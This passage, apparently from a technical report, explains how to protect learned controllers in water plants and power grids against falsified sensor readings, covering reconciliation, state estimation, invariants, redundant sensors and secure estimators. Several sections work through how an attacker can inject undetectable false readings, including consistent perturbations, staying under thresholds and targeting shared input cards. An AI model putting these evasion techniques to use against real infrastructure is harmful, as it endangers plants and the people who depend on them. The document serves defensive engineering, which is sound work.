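Suppose the example tank's outlet pipe splits into two branches, each with its own meter. While the level is steady, inflow equals outflow, and outflow equals the sum of the branches. All four meters have noise of 0.1 litres a second. An attacker makes the outflow meter read 9 instead of 10. (The table leaves out noise, and flows are in litres a second.)

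| Meter | True flow | Received | Reconciled | Adjustment | Adjustment in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow | 10 | 10 | 9.6 | −0.4 | 5.2 |
| Outflow | 10 | 9 | 9.6 | +0.6 | 7.7 |
| Branch 1 | 6 | 6 | 5.8 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Branch 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 | −0.2 | 3.2 |

The four reconciled flows balance exactly, but all of them are wrong because the calculation has spread one meter's error across the other three. Engineers call this smearing. A policy that received the reconciled values would get four wrong readings instead of one.

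The owner therefore has to test the adjustments before using the results. A global test adds up the squared adjustments, each divided by the variance of its meter's noise. Without gross errors, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are balances. With two balances and no gross errors, the sum would exceed 13.8 only once in a thousand times, but here it is 60.

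To find the faulty meter, the owner divides each adjustment by its standard deviation in normal operation, as in the last column. For meters with independent errors, this is the maximum power measurement test, which *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) uses for flow metering. The outflow meter has the largest value, so the owner removes it and reconciles the other three. They balance without adjustment and give the correct outflow of 10.

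This works for one bad meter. If the attacker makes the inflow and outflow meters both read 9, the global test still raises an alarm, with a sum of 40. But the two unaltered branch meters now have the largest values, 6.3 standard deviations, while the two false readings have only 2.6. An owner who removes the meters with the largest values would discard good readings and keep the false ones.

Reconciliation can also cover substances carried by the water. Schoenenberger (2015), in a master's thesis, balanced both water and suspended solids in a simulated wastewater plant. The solids in a stream equal its flow times its concentration, so a false flow reading can cause errors in both balances. When a plant isn't in steady state, the balances also need a term for changes in storage. Bagajewicz and Jiang (2000) trace methods for these dynamic balances back to 1977, when Stanley and Mah adapted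 the Kalman filter for this purpose.

### State estimation in power grids

At every bus in a power grid, the power that flows in equals the power that flows out. Control centres use this to estimate the condition of the whole grid from readings taken at about the same moment:

z = Hx + e

- z is the list of m meter readings, such as the power on each line.
- x is the state, a list of n numbers. In the simplest model these are the voltage angles, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each bus runs ahead of or behind a reference.
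- H says how each reading depends on the state. It follows from which lines connect which buses and from the lines' electrical properties.
- e is the measurement noise.

(The letters are those that power engineers use. Earlier, z and W had other meanings.)

The weighted least-squares estimate is:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

W is a diagonal matrix that weights each meter by one divided by its noise variance. The estimate x̂ fits the readings z as closely as any state can, leaving the error z − Hx̂. Unlike the residual of a Kalman filter, this error uses an estimate made from the same readings that are being tested.

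The bad-data test sums the squares of the remaining errors, weighted by W, and compares the sum with a threshold. With Gaussian noise and no bad data, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom. If the grid has only as many independent readings as state variables, the estimate fits any readings exactly, so the test can't detect bad data.

The tank and its branches fit the same equation. The two branch flows are the state, and the four meters give the readings, which leaves two degrees of freedom, one for each balance. For linear balances, reconciliation and state estimation give the same results.

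### False readings that leave the error unchanged

In 2009, three computer scientists showed that this test has a blind spot that no threshold can remove. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, considered perturbations of the form a = Hc, where c is any list of changes to the state. The proof takes two steps:

1. The estimate moves by exactly c, because (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c.
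2. The remaining error is z + Hc − H(x̂ + c), which is z − Hx̂, the same as without the attack.

The false readings are the ones the meters would have produced, with the same noise, if the grid's state had been x + c, so no test that uses only this one set of readings can detect them. Whether they also agree with earlier and later readings depends on the plant's dynamics.

In the tank example, c could be a drop of 1 litre a second in branch 1. Hc then lowers three meter readings by 1 and leaves the fourth unchanged, so the received flows are 9, 9, 5 and 4. Both balances close, so these three consistent false readings raise no alarm. A single false reading raised an alarm that identified the false meter, while two raised an alarm that pointed to correct meters.

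The attack presupposes a lot. In a longer version of the work, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) list two requirements:

- **Knowledge of H.** The attacker has to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often because of maintenance and outages and is normally available only in the control centre.
- **Access to the right meters.** The attacker has to alter every reading that Hc changes, and many of those meters stand in protected substations.

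The second requirement can be modest because each reading depends on only a few state variables. In a simulated grid with 1,122 meters, ten were enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one state variable.

An attacker with a slightly wrong H usually leaves a trace in the remaining error. *Targeted False Data Injection Attack against DC State Estimation without Line Parameters* (2021) shows that this error depends on the mistake in H multiplied by the intended change, and that the trace disappears if the grid has no redundant meters. Extra meters therefore help detect attackers who know H only approximately.

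The 2009 proof covers the DC power flow model, which is a linear approximation. Real grids follow nonlinear equations, and Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, found that the test may also miss false readings that satisfy those equations. They constructed examples from data and the general form of the equations, so keeping the exact grid model secret isn't a reliable defense.

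Liu and colleagues point out that control-room staff usually take part in decisions and may notice something odd. A learned controller that acts directly on the state estimate would remove this safeguard.

### Invariants written from design documents

Many plants lack the meters for a full balance, but a rule such as "if the inlet valve is open and the outlet pump is off, the level rises" needs only a level sensor and the states of the valve and pump. Such a rule is an invariant, a condition that must hold whenever the plant is in a given state. It is easy to write and to explain to an operator, but it checks only the direction of the change. In the example tank, the level should rise by 50 mm per sample in this state, but a false reading that rises by 1 mm also satisfies the rule.

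*Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* reports how rules written from the design of the SWaT water-treatment testbed performed against independent attack teams. The detector, Water Defense, combined rules about valves and pumps with a mass balance for each tank. In 2016 it detected 10 of 18 attacks. Six of the eight it missed did not disturb the water treatment during the observation period. Another missed attack involved a chemical dosing pump, and no rule covered the chemistry.

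The designers added rules, and in 2017 the detector caught 21 of the 28 attacks it was meant to catch. Many attackers operated pumps and valves directly, so these counts are not a detection rate for false readings. Some missed attacks did involve readings. When a sensor's signal stopped for a few seconds, both the controller and the rules kept using the last stored value.

Detection also depended on where the rules got their data. A second copy of the rules read data from the plant's archive and caught three attacks on archived data that the copy inside the controllers could not detect. For a learned controller, the check should use the same values that the policy receives, from the same point in the network.

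### Invariants mined from data

Writing rules by hand is slow, and engineers rarely think of conditions that link distant parts of a plant. Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, had a program find them in recordings of normal operation:

1. It turns each second of data into a list of true statements, such as "the pump is on" or "the level is rising at its usual filling rate".
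2. It looks for rules of the form "whenever these statements are true, so are those" and keeps the ones that the recording never breaks.
3. It discards rules that rest on too few examples, since they may hold by coincidence.
4. It tunes the last step on further attack-free data, so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate.

On SWaT, the program learned from five days of data and used two more for tuning. Feng and colleagues then compared the mined rules with 38 design rules on four days of data that contained 36 types of attack.

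| Set of rules | Attack samples flagged | Normal samples flagged | Attack types detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 from the design | 75.9% | 0.51% | 18 of 36 |
| 5,805 mined, strict tuning | 70.9% | 0.03% | 19 of 36 |
| 17,737 mined, looser tuning | 78.8% | 0.12% | 33 of 36 |

At one sample a second, the design rules flagged normal operation for about 440 seconds a day, compared with about 26 and 100 seconds for the two mined sets. Consecutive flagged seconds may amount to one alarm, but the design rules would probably still burden control room operators. Part of the difference comes from noise. On the WADI testbed, one design rule with a threshold of 60 caused 55 false positives, while the mined version, with a threshold of about 59.04, caused none.

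The detection figures make the rules look better than they are, because Feng and colleagues counted an attack type as detected if the rules flagged a larger share of its samples than of normal samples. When they required five times the normal share, the counts fell to 15, 15 and 31. Long attacks also dominate the first column. Averaged over attack types, the design rules flagged only 30% of samples and the larger mined set 49%. Both mined sets beat a neural-network predictor with a similar false-alarm setting, but the predictor used a stateless test, so the result doesn't show that invariants beat CUSUM.

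Mined rules, like a process model fitted to old records, can become outdated when a learned controller takes over. The program finds many of its thresholds from the sensor values at which pumps and valves switched. A rule such as "if the level is below 800 mm, the pump is off" describes how the old controller ran the pump, and a policy that runs the pump at 750 mm breaks the rule even though nothing is wrong. The owner can keep the rules that express physical laws and mine the others again.

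Someone also has to check that the rules make physical sense. *INVARLLM* (2024) uses a language model to help extract invariants as equations. Its list for SWaT includes correct tank balances, but one entry gives the pressure drop across a filter as proportional to the flow, and another gives it as proportional to the square of the flow. They can't both be true over a wide range of flows.

### What balances miss

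An **unmeasured flow** prevents a balance from revealing false readings. If branch 2 had no meter, the owner could compute its flow as the outflow minus the flow in branch 1. But a false reading on branch 1 would then change only the computed flow in branch 2, and the balance would still hold.

In a mass balance, a leak can look like a meter error. If half a litre a second escapes after the outflow meter, the imbalance is the same as if a branch meter read too low by the same amount. The consultancy Greg Stanley and Associates describes early tests that searched for both causes by analysing the imbalance at each junction, but the balance alone isn't always enough to distinguish them. If the owner allows for leakage by permanently tolerating an unexplained loss of 0.5 litres a second at the tank, an attacker can hide a surplus of that size, which fills the 0.3 m margin in 20 minutes.

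Slow drifts can stay within the uncertainty of the meters. Over ten minutes, three standard deviations of noise come to 21 mm. A possible combined error of 0.1 litres a second in the flow meters adds 30 mm, so the owner has to tolerate an imbalance of 51 mm. An attacker who alters only the level reading and stays just inside that limit uses up the margin in about an hour.

A longer window helps only to a limited extent because it doesn't reduce the constant error. With a one-hour window, the attacker needs about 80 minutes, and no window can extend this beyond 100 minutes. Raising that limit requires better-calibrated flow meters, and halving their constant error would double it.

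**Falsifications that satisfy every balance** have no such time limit. Feng and colleagues designed attacks on WADI that could preserve the material balance while pushing the process into an abnormal state. Suppose the example tank's outlet is shut and the attacker reports a steady level and an outflow of 10 litres a second. The inflow, outflow and level readings agree, but the water reaches the rim in 60 seconds. The branch meters would reveal the attack at once by showing no flow, unless the attacker can alter them too.

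## Redundant and diverse sensors

A second level sensor on the example tank would expose the falsified level and outflow readings within seconds, unless the attacker controls that sensor too.

### Two level sensors on the tank

Suppose the owner adds a second level sensor with the same 3 mm noise. While both sensors work, their readings differ only by noise, and the difference has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 mm. If an alarm is raised whenever the readings differ by more than 4 standard deviations, or 17 mm, noise causes a false alarm about every two days.

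An attacker who controls one of the two level sensors can move its reading at most about 17 mm from the other's without raising the alarm, which is about 6% of the tank's 300 mm margin. This limit does not grow with time, because the second sensor measures the water again at every sample. The earlier checks all allowed larger errors in longer attacks, because the Kalman filter's prediction follows a false reading and the mass balance has to tolerate flow-meter errors that add up.

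To use the full 17 mm, an attacker must also read the second sensor and allow for its noise. An attacker who can't read it and instead subtracts 8.5 mm from the first sensor's readings sets off the alarm about every seven minutes.

The owner can detect smaller lasting errors by averaging the difference. Averaging over 100 samples, or 17 minutes, reduces the noise to 0.4 mm. Allowing 5 mm for imperfect calibration, the owner could set a second threshold just below 7 mm for the average and keep the 17 mm threshold for sudden errors. How strongly the policy reacts to the remaining error still depends on the policy's local gain, which neither threshold limits.

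When the two sensors disagree, the owner knows that at least one reading is wrong but needs a third source of information to tell which.

### Voting, medians and intervals

Plants often use three switches to detect a high level and shut the inlet when at least two of them trip. With this two-out-of-three vote, one faulty switch can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one. If each switch is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are wrong at once about 0.03% of the time.

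For continuous readings, the equivalent is the median, the middle value of the three. If one reading is false, the median still lies between the two correct readings or equals one of them. An attacker can shift the median most by reporting an extreme value, which makes it the lower or higher of the two correct readings. In the tank, this shifts the median by 1.7 mm on average. The error in the mean has no such limit, and one reading that is 300 mm too low lowers the mean by 100 mm. In normal operation, the median is slightly noisier than the mean, with a standard deviation of 2.0 mm compared with 1.7 mm.

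Keith Marzullo's interval fusion also shows how uncertain the result is. Each sensor supplies an interval that should contain the true value. If at most f of n sensors are wrong, the fused interval runs from the lowest to the highest point that at least n − f intervals cover. Suppose the tank's three sensors each have an interval of ±9 mm, the true level is 1,000 mm, and an attacker controls the third sensor.

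| Sensor | Reading | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,001 mm | 992 to 1,010 mm |
| Second | 996 mm | 987 to 1,005 mm |
| Third, altered | 985 mm | 976 to 994 mm |

At least two intervals cover every point from 987 to 1,005 mm, so that is the fused interval. If the attacker reports 970 mm instead, the third interval no longer overlaps the others. The fused interval shrinks to 992 to 1,005 mm, and the owner can see which sensor is wrong. The attacker therefore does more harm with a modest error than with a large one, but can't move the result outside the range that the two correct intervals span. An owner worried about overflow can use the top of the fused interval as the level.

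All three methods fail when the attacker controls two of the three sensors. If both report 900 mm, the median is 900 mm, and the one correct reading looks like the fault. The owner needs 2k + 1 sensors to tolerate k false readings of the same quantity.

### The security index

Few plants have three sensors on every quantity, but they can often use a physical law to compute one quantity from measurements of others. This is called analytical redundancy. With it, the number of false readings a plant can tolerate no longer depends only on how many sensors measure each quantity.

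A sensor's security index is the fewest sensors, including that one, that an attacker must control to alter its reading undetectably when there is no noise. The plant's index is the lowest index of any of its sensors. The tank's reconciliation example, with its four flow meters and two balances, shows how to count it.

| Meter | Smallest undetectable change that includes it | Index |
|---|---|---|
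| Inflow | inflow, outflow and one branch all fall by the same amount | 3 |
| Outflow | the same three meters | 3 |
| Branch 1 | branch 1 falls and branch 2 rises by the same amount | 2 |
| Branch 2 | the same two meters | 2 |

Each of these changes has the form a = Hc, so it satisfies both balances. The plant's index is 2 because of the branches. A second meter on branch 1 would raise it to 3, but a second meter on the inlet would leave it at 2. An owner should therefore compute the index for each possible location before buying a sensor.

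In *On Redundant Observability*, Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) give a formula for plants that change over time. A linear plant has certain natural modes, patterns in its state that keep their shape as they grow, fade or persist. For each mode, the owner counts the sensors whose readings respond to it, and the lowest count is the plant's index. (If several modes change at the same rate, the owner also has to check their combinations.)

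In one example, springs join three rotating masses. Three sensors each measure the angle of one mass, and two measure the difference between neighbouring angles. If all three masses turn by the same amount, the three angle readings change but the two difference readings do not, so the index is 3. An attacker who controls the three angle sensors can shift their readings equally, and the false angles will still be consistent with the other two readings.

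### Why locating a false sensor takes twice the redundancy

A plant is s-sparse observable if its full state can still be computed from the remaining sensors' readings over time after any s sensors are removed. The security index is one more than the largest s for which this holds. Without noise, s-sparse observability is enough to detect any attack on up to s sensors. Finding the true state during such an attack requires 2s-sparse observability.

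The four flow meters can lose any one meter, so they are 1-sparse observable. They can't lose both branch meters, because nothing would then show how the flow divides. Suppose the true flows are 10, 10, 6 and 4 litres a second, and an attacker makes branch 1 read 5. The branches no longer add up to the outflow, so the check raises an alarm. But there are two explanations, each with one false meter:

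- Branch 1 is wrong, and the branches really carry 6 and 4.
- Branch 2 is wrong, and they really carry 5 and 5.

No test on these readings can distinguish between them. Adding a second meter to branch 1 makes the plant 2-sparse observable. The two meters on branch 1 then read 5 and 6. The second reading agrees with the balance, so the owner can identify the first as false.

The same argument works in general. If a plant is not 2s-sparse observable, two different states give identical readings on all but 2s sensors. The attacker can make half of those 2s sensors fit the first state and the other half fit the second. Either state could then be the true one, with s false sensors in each case.

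Suppose the plant is 2s-sparse observable and two states both fit the readings, each with at most s false sensors. At most 2s sensors are false under one state or the other, so the remaining sensors are correct under both. These are enough to determine the state, so the two states are the same. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends this proof to a class of nonlinear plants.

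Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015) point out in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* that error-correcting codes follow the same rule. If any two valid messages differ in at least four symbols, a receiver can detect up to three wrong symbols but correct only one. In a plant, the state corresponds to the message and each sensor's record to a symbol.

Even a lot of redundancy can be too little to recover the state during an attack. In one example, any two of five sensors are enough to compute the state, and the attacker controls two. One reading fits two different states, two readings fit only the first state, and the other two fit only the second. No state fits all five readings, so the attack is obvious, but either conflicting pair could be the false one, so the true state remains unknown. To recover it for certain, each sensor would have to be sufficient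 on its own.

*Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) notes that s-sparse observability alone still limits the states that fit the readings to a finite number. In the flow example there are two, and the owner could send someone to look at either branch to find out which is correct.

Recovery is never possible once the attacker controls half or more of the sensors. The requirement is stricter if some commands are altered before they reach the plant. Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019) prove in *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* that with up to r false actuators and s false sensors, the state must remain computable after removing any 2s sensors and treating any 2r commands as unknown.

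*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which studies learned control in mobile networks, finds that a safety guarantee based on the recovered state fails abruptly rather than gradually when the plant no longer meets the condition. The median of the tank's sensor readings also fails abruptly, since one false sensor shifts it by 1.7 mm and two can shift it by any amount.

### A secure state estimator

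A secure state estimator computes the plant's state even though some unknown sensors are false. The design by Mishra and colleagues assumes that the attacker controls at most k of p sensors and that these stay the same throughout:

1. List every subset of p − k sensors. At least one of them contains no false sensor.
2. Run a separate Kalman filter on each subset.
3. Over a window of many samples, average the squares and products of each filter's residuals, and compare them with the values expected without an attack.
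4. Use the state estimate of a subset that passes.

The chosen subset may still contain sensors with false readings. But if the plant is 2k-sparse observable, the correct sensors in the subset are enough to determine the state. If the false readings moved the estimate much, the residuals of the correct sensors would grow and the subset would fail the test.

With a long enough window, the estimator's average squared error is almost certainly at most slightly higher than that of a Kalman filter using the worst subset of p − k correct sensors. No estimator can guarantee a lower error than that filter's, because the attacker could make the other k sensors report zero, which removes all the information they provide.

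For the tank with three level sensors and correct flow meters, this guarantee reduces accuracy only slightly. The error of the predicted level has a standard deviation of 1.2 mm with three correct sensors and 1.3 mm with two.

The drawback is that the window is long. Averages over 100 samples, or 17 minutes, still vary by about 14%. If the owner sets the threshold at four times that variation, a pair of sensors can pass with one of them off by about 5 mm, which moves the estimate by about 2.5 mm. That error is small, but with the outlet shut the tank overflows after only six samples, far fewer than the 100 in the window. An owner should therefore keep the simple comparison between sensors running alongside the estimator to catch large errors at once.

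In a simulation with 20 state variables and five sensors, two of which gave false readings, only the correct one of the ten subsets passed the test. The false readings were random, so this result shows that the method works but provides little evidence about how it would perform against an informed attacker. The claim that it works against such an attacker depends on the proof.

### The cost of searching

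The number of subsets grows quickly:

| Sensors | False sensors to tolerate | Subsets to test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 15 | 5 | 3,003 |
| 30 | 10 | about 30 million |

Mishra and colleagues shorten the search with a solver for logical constraints. When a subset fails, the program looks for a smaller group of sensors within it that contradict one another, then rules out every subset that contains that group. With 15 sensors, a third of them giving false readings, this was about ten times as fast as trying the subsets one by one. But the comparison covered only the search, and the program still ran a Kalman filter for every subset.

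Lee and colleagues avoid most of those filters by giving each sensor its own small observer, which estimates only the part of the state that can be determined from that sensor. For 15 sensors, that means 15 observers instead of 3,003 filters. The estimator searches for sensors with false readings only when the current set fails a check, and in normal operation it needs just one simple calculation per sample.

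If noise never exceeds a known maximum, the error of the estimate is provably at most a constant times a bound computed from that maximum, however large the attack is. The constant is large if the state is barely computable after removing the worst 2s sensors, where s is the number of false sensors to tolerate. A plant can therefore be 2s-sparse observable and still have an error bound too large to be useful, so its owner should compute the constant as well as check for 2s-sparse observability.

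In *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) prove that recovering the state is NP-hard in general, so no known method stays fast in the worst case as sensors are added. But they also found a fast method for plants in which each mode can be observed by at least 2s + 1 sensors. Adding sensors for the least observed modes can therefore make the calculation easier as well as the plant safer. A plant owner can also divide the problem into smaller parts. For a tank with three level sensors, for example, it is enough to take the median reading.

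Another approach skips the search and limits how far any one sensor can move the estimate. *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (He, Ren and colleagues, 2020) caps the residual used in each correction. In the tank, a cap of 10 mm limits the shift from any single reading to 2.1 mm, however false the reading is.

If the attack continues, the correct sensors pull the estimate back. With three level sensors of equal weight and a cap of 10 mm, one false sensor can hold the estimate at most 5 mm from the true level, ignoring noise. This is worse than the median, but the method also works when sensors measure different things and when the attacker switches from one set of sensors to another. Its weakness is that a high cap gives the attacker more influence, while a low one makes the filter slow to follow correct readings after a real disturbance.

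### Nonlinear plants

The same counting rule applies to many nonlinear plants. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) again gives each sensor its own observer. Detecting up to q false sensors requires that the state can still be computed after removing any q sensors, and recovering the state requires that it can still be computed after removing any 2q. If the method raises no alarm, either there is no attack or the attack is too small to distinguish from noise and disturbances.

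Whether a sensor reveals part of the state can depend on the control action, so the method requires plants in which the sensor reveals that part under every action. The observers' speed is adjustable, but a faster setting may leave a larger error under noise.

Meters in power grids don't always report at fixed intervals. *Secure estimator design for Lur'e-type systems with nonuniformly and synchronously sampled measurements* (Gootzen and Chong, 2026) presents an estimator that handles irregular samples for a class of nonlinear plants. It works if the gaps between samples have a known maximum and the attacker controls fewer than half of the sensors. The bound on its error doesn't depend on the attack, and Gootzen and Chong demonstrated the estimator on a model of a low-voltage distribution grid.

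### Sensors that fail together

All these guarantees depend on k, the number of sensors an attacker controls. The owner can't calculate k from the readings and has to work it out from how the sensors are built, connected and maintained. Sensors that share something an attacker can reach count as one.

| Shared element | How the readings go wrong together | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Network or input card | an attacker alters both readings in one place | separate wiring to separate cards |
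| Controller | one altered program changes every reading it passes on | a second controller, or a direct connection to the check |
| Supplier | the same software flaw or update affects both | different makes with different software |
| Calibration tool | a wrong reference gives both the same offset | separate references, or a manual measurement |
| Physical principle | foam on the water misleads two ultrasonic sensors alike | a pressure sensor at the bottom of the tank |

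Suppose two of the tank's three level sensors use the same input card. An attacker who controls the card also controls the median. The owner can test a design for this weakness by applying sparse observability to groups of sensors instead of single sensors. The two sensors on the card form one group, and the third sensor forms the other. The level can still be computed if either group is removed, so the check can detect an attack on one of them. Removing both leaves no level sensor, so the owner can't tell which group is false.

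The wrong calibration reference is especially hard to notice. If both level sensors read 50 mm low from the start, the difference between them is zero. The mass balance doesn't reveal the error either, because it compares the flows only with changes in level. A vote doesn't help if the attacker can alter its result before it reaches the policy, so the voting should take place as close to the policy as possible.

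Reliability engineers describe ordinary shared failures with a beta factor, the fraction of a sensor's failures that affect all the redundant sensors at once. If each of two sensors is wrong 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are wrong 0.01% of the time. With a beta factor of 5%, both are wrong about 0.06% of the time, six times as often. Adding more identical sensors hardly helps, because the shared failures affect them too. This figure is too optimistic against an attacker who is looking for the shared element and will target it.

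Redundant sensors can mislead a controller, even without an attack, when most of them fail in the same way. In November 2014, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 was climbing out of Bilbao when two of its three angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, froze in nearly the same position. The flight computers, working as designed, used the two readings that agreed, calculated that the aircraft was close to a stall, and pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 1,200 metres before the pilots stopped the descent.

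### What diversity costs

Sensors that work on different principles are less likely to fail together, but they agree less closely in normal operation. If the tank's second level sensor is a pressure sensor with 6 mm of noise, the difference between the two sensors has a standard deviation of 6.7 mm, and the threshold at 4 standard deviations rises from 17 to 27 mm.

A pressure sensor also measures the weight of the water above it rather than the water's height. Water at 25 °C is about 0.3% less dense than at 5 °C, so at a level of 1,000 mm the reading changes by 3 mm between winter and summer. If the check allows for this change, an attacker who controls one sensor can shift its reading undetected by about 30 mm instead of 17 mm. That is still only a tenth of the margin, and it is worth accepting if two identical sensors would have shared a weakness that let the attacker control both.

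Maintenance is probably the larger burden. Each type of sensor needs its own spare parts, tests and trained staff, and a backup that nobody understands can be broken for months before anyone notices. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England, a petrol tank had a level gauge for the operators and a separate switch meant to stop the filling automatically. In December 2005 the gauge stuck, as it had repeatedly in the preceding months, and the switch didn't work either. The tank overflowed and the vapour exploded.

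British regulators found that the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position, and that the people who installed and operated it had not fully understood this. The two devices were diverse, but the depot had no working protection against an overflow. Continuously comparing two level sensors would reveal a stuck gauge as soon as the level moved. A switch that trips only when the tank is too full can fail unnoticed, so the owner has to test it regularly, from the sensor to the valve.

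## Giving the controller a filtered state estimate

Even with redundant sensors, a perturbation small enough to pass the checks still reaches the policy. The owner can weaken it by giving the policy the state estimate instead of the readings. The Kalman filter already computes this estimate, so the change needs no new equipment. If the plant has enough sensors, the owner can also use an estimator that compares subsets of sensors and leaves out the false ones.

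### What the filter removes

The example tank's filter has a gain of 0.21, so each level reading moves the estimate by 21% of the residual. As long as the flow meters are correct, a perturbation a(k) causes this error in the estimate:

error(k) = 0.79 × error(k−1) + 0.21 × a(k)

If only one reading is false, the estimate shifts by 21% of the perturbation, and the shift then shrinks by 21% per sample. If the perturbation changes sign at every sample, each new error partly cancels the previous ones, and the error in the estimate settles at about 12% (0.21/1.79) of the perturbation's size. A constant bias accumulates, and after n samples the estimate has shifted by a fraction 1 − 0.79ⁿ of the bias.

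| Perturbation of the level reading | Share that reaches the policy |
|---|---|
| Changes sign at every sample | about 12% |
| One sample only | 21%, then fading |
| Rises and falls once every 100 seconds | about 36% |
| Constant, after ten samples | about 90% |
| Rises and falls once every ten minutes | about 91% |

The filter therefore removes fast perturbations and passes slow ones. The earlier policy with a gain of 20 points per millimetre cut the pump by 40 points when the reading was 2 mm too low. With the filter, the first false reading lowers the estimate by only 0.42 mm, so the policy cuts the pump by about 8 points and the water rises 4 mm instead of 20 mm. But if the bias has lasted ten samples when the tank reaches the steep part of the policy, the estimate is 1.8 mm too low and the policy cuts the pump by 36 points.

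The filter spreads the error from a single false reading over successive estimates. Their errors are 21%, 17%, 13% and so on of the perturbation, adding up to 100%. This helps if the policy switches the pump to full speed at a level 5 mm away, because a 10 mm perturbation moves the estimate by only 2.1 mm. If the switching level is 1 mm away, the filter makes things worse, because the estimate stays on the wrong side of that level for four samples instead of one.

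A constant bias, like the reading that stayed 20 mm too low in the earlier example, shows in the residual mainly when it starts and has shifted the estimate least.

### Delay and lost signals

The filter delays only the changes that the flow meters miss, because the process model adds metered changes to the estimate immediately. Suppose the outlet closes but the outflow meter sticks at 10 litres a second. The true level rises by 50 mm per sample, while the model predicts no rise. When the water reaches the rim after six samples, the estimate is still 142 mm below it.

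The first residual in this case is 50 mm, so the check raises an alarm at once. But the policy acts on the estimate, and if the owner excludes from the estimate any readings that raise an alarm, the policy gets no information about the rise. The tank therefore needs an overflow shutoff that uses the raw level reading or a separate switch.

Filtering also lets the flow meters affect the level that the policy receives. An attacker who can alter only a flow meter can't change a raw level reading, but with the filter they can keep the estimate 7.9 mm from the true level while holding the residual just under the 10 mm threshold. This error doesn't grow, because the correct level readings keep moving the estimate back toward the true level.

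An owner without a process model might smooth the readings instead, giving each new one a weight of 0.21, but this is riskier than using a Kalman filter. Suppose the policy changes the pump by 2 points per millimetre of level error, which cancels the error in one step if the policy receives the true level. A tanker then suddenly adds 40 litres, raising the water by 20 mm. The Kalman filter accounts for the water that the pump has already removed, so the level returns smoothly to its target. If the readings are only smoothed, the average stays high after the pump has corrected the level, so the policy keeps pumping and the water falls about 9 mm below the target.

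Training on true levels does not expose a policy to either kind of delay. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that adding a filter to a policy's output after training can cause anomalous behaviour, because the filter changes the plant response that the neural network has learned. A filter on the input is in the same feedback loop and carries the same risk.

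### Why separate design gives no guarantee

Engineers often design the estimator and the controller separately and then join them. For linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) problems, this gives the best possible result. In these problems the plant is linear, the noise is Gaussian, and the cost is a sum of squares of the state and the control actions. The proof rests on two facts:

1. The estimator includes every control action in its prediction, so no action can make the estimation error larger or smaller.
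2. With a squared cost, the expected total is the cost of controlling a known state plus a separate term for the estimation error. The best action for the estimate is therefore also the best action under uncertainty.

The second fact fails for most neural policies, because their rewards usually aren't sums of squares. A policy trained on true levels may hold the water 2 mm below a high-level shutoff, since that was safe in training. The tank's state estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1.4 mm, so with the policy acting on that estimate, the true level would be above the shutoff about 7% of the time. A policy trained on estimates could learn to leave more room. The first fact can fail too, because in a nonlinear plant the control action can affect how much the sensors reveal about the state.

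The separation fails under deliberate perturbations, even in a linear plant. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, derived the best linear controller for disturbances that are partly random and partly chosen by an adversary. The worst-case adversary links the estimation error to future control performance, so the engineer has to design the estimator and the controller together. The paper also cites a 1978 result that LQG controllers can be arbitrarily fragile to small errors in the process model. Separation guarantees the best average performance only on the assumed plant, so it does not ensure that the real plant is safe.

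### Training on estimates or adding the filter later

It is safer to put the filter in the simulator first and train the policy on the filter's estimates. The policy then learns to act with the same delay and errors it will encounter in the plant.

The choice of filter can also affect whether the policy learns. Reinforcement learning assumes that the policy's input contains everything needed to predict what comes next, apart from chance. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* reports preliminary results in which adding a filter during training made learning fail completely, probably because the filter broke this assumption. Giving the policy a history of past states would fix this but make the learning problem larger. A Kalman filter with a correct linear model mostly avoids the problem, because the next estimate depends only on the present estimate,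 the action and new random error.

*Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Continuous-State POMDPs* (2016) supports training with the filter. (A POMDP is a control problem in which the controller can't observe the full state.) The method used a filter both when running the controller and when predicting a policy's results during learning. Its predictions were more accurate than those of an earlier method that did not filter at both stages, and it learned a good policy under heavy sensor noise from less than 30 seconds of interaction. The paper also suggests giving the policy the variance of the estimate so it can act more cautiously when the state is uncertain.

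A more recent approach trains the filter and the policy together. *Uncertainty Representations in State-Space Layers for Deep Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) built Kalman filter layers into the neural network and tested them on nine simulated control tasks with Gaussian noise. These layers handled the noise better than two common types of memory layer, though how much they helped depended on the task.

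A filter can also work when it is added after the controller is trained. *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies* (2026) tested this with a controller for a simulated fluid flow. The filter gave each noisy measurement a weight of one tenth and its own prediction a weight of nine tenths, and the controller received the resulting estimates without retraining. The average cost over eight test cases was 74.92, compared with 71.93 for a controller trained by a standard method. The difference could plausibly have been as large as 7.08, just inside the limit of 7.19 that the experimenters set in advance.

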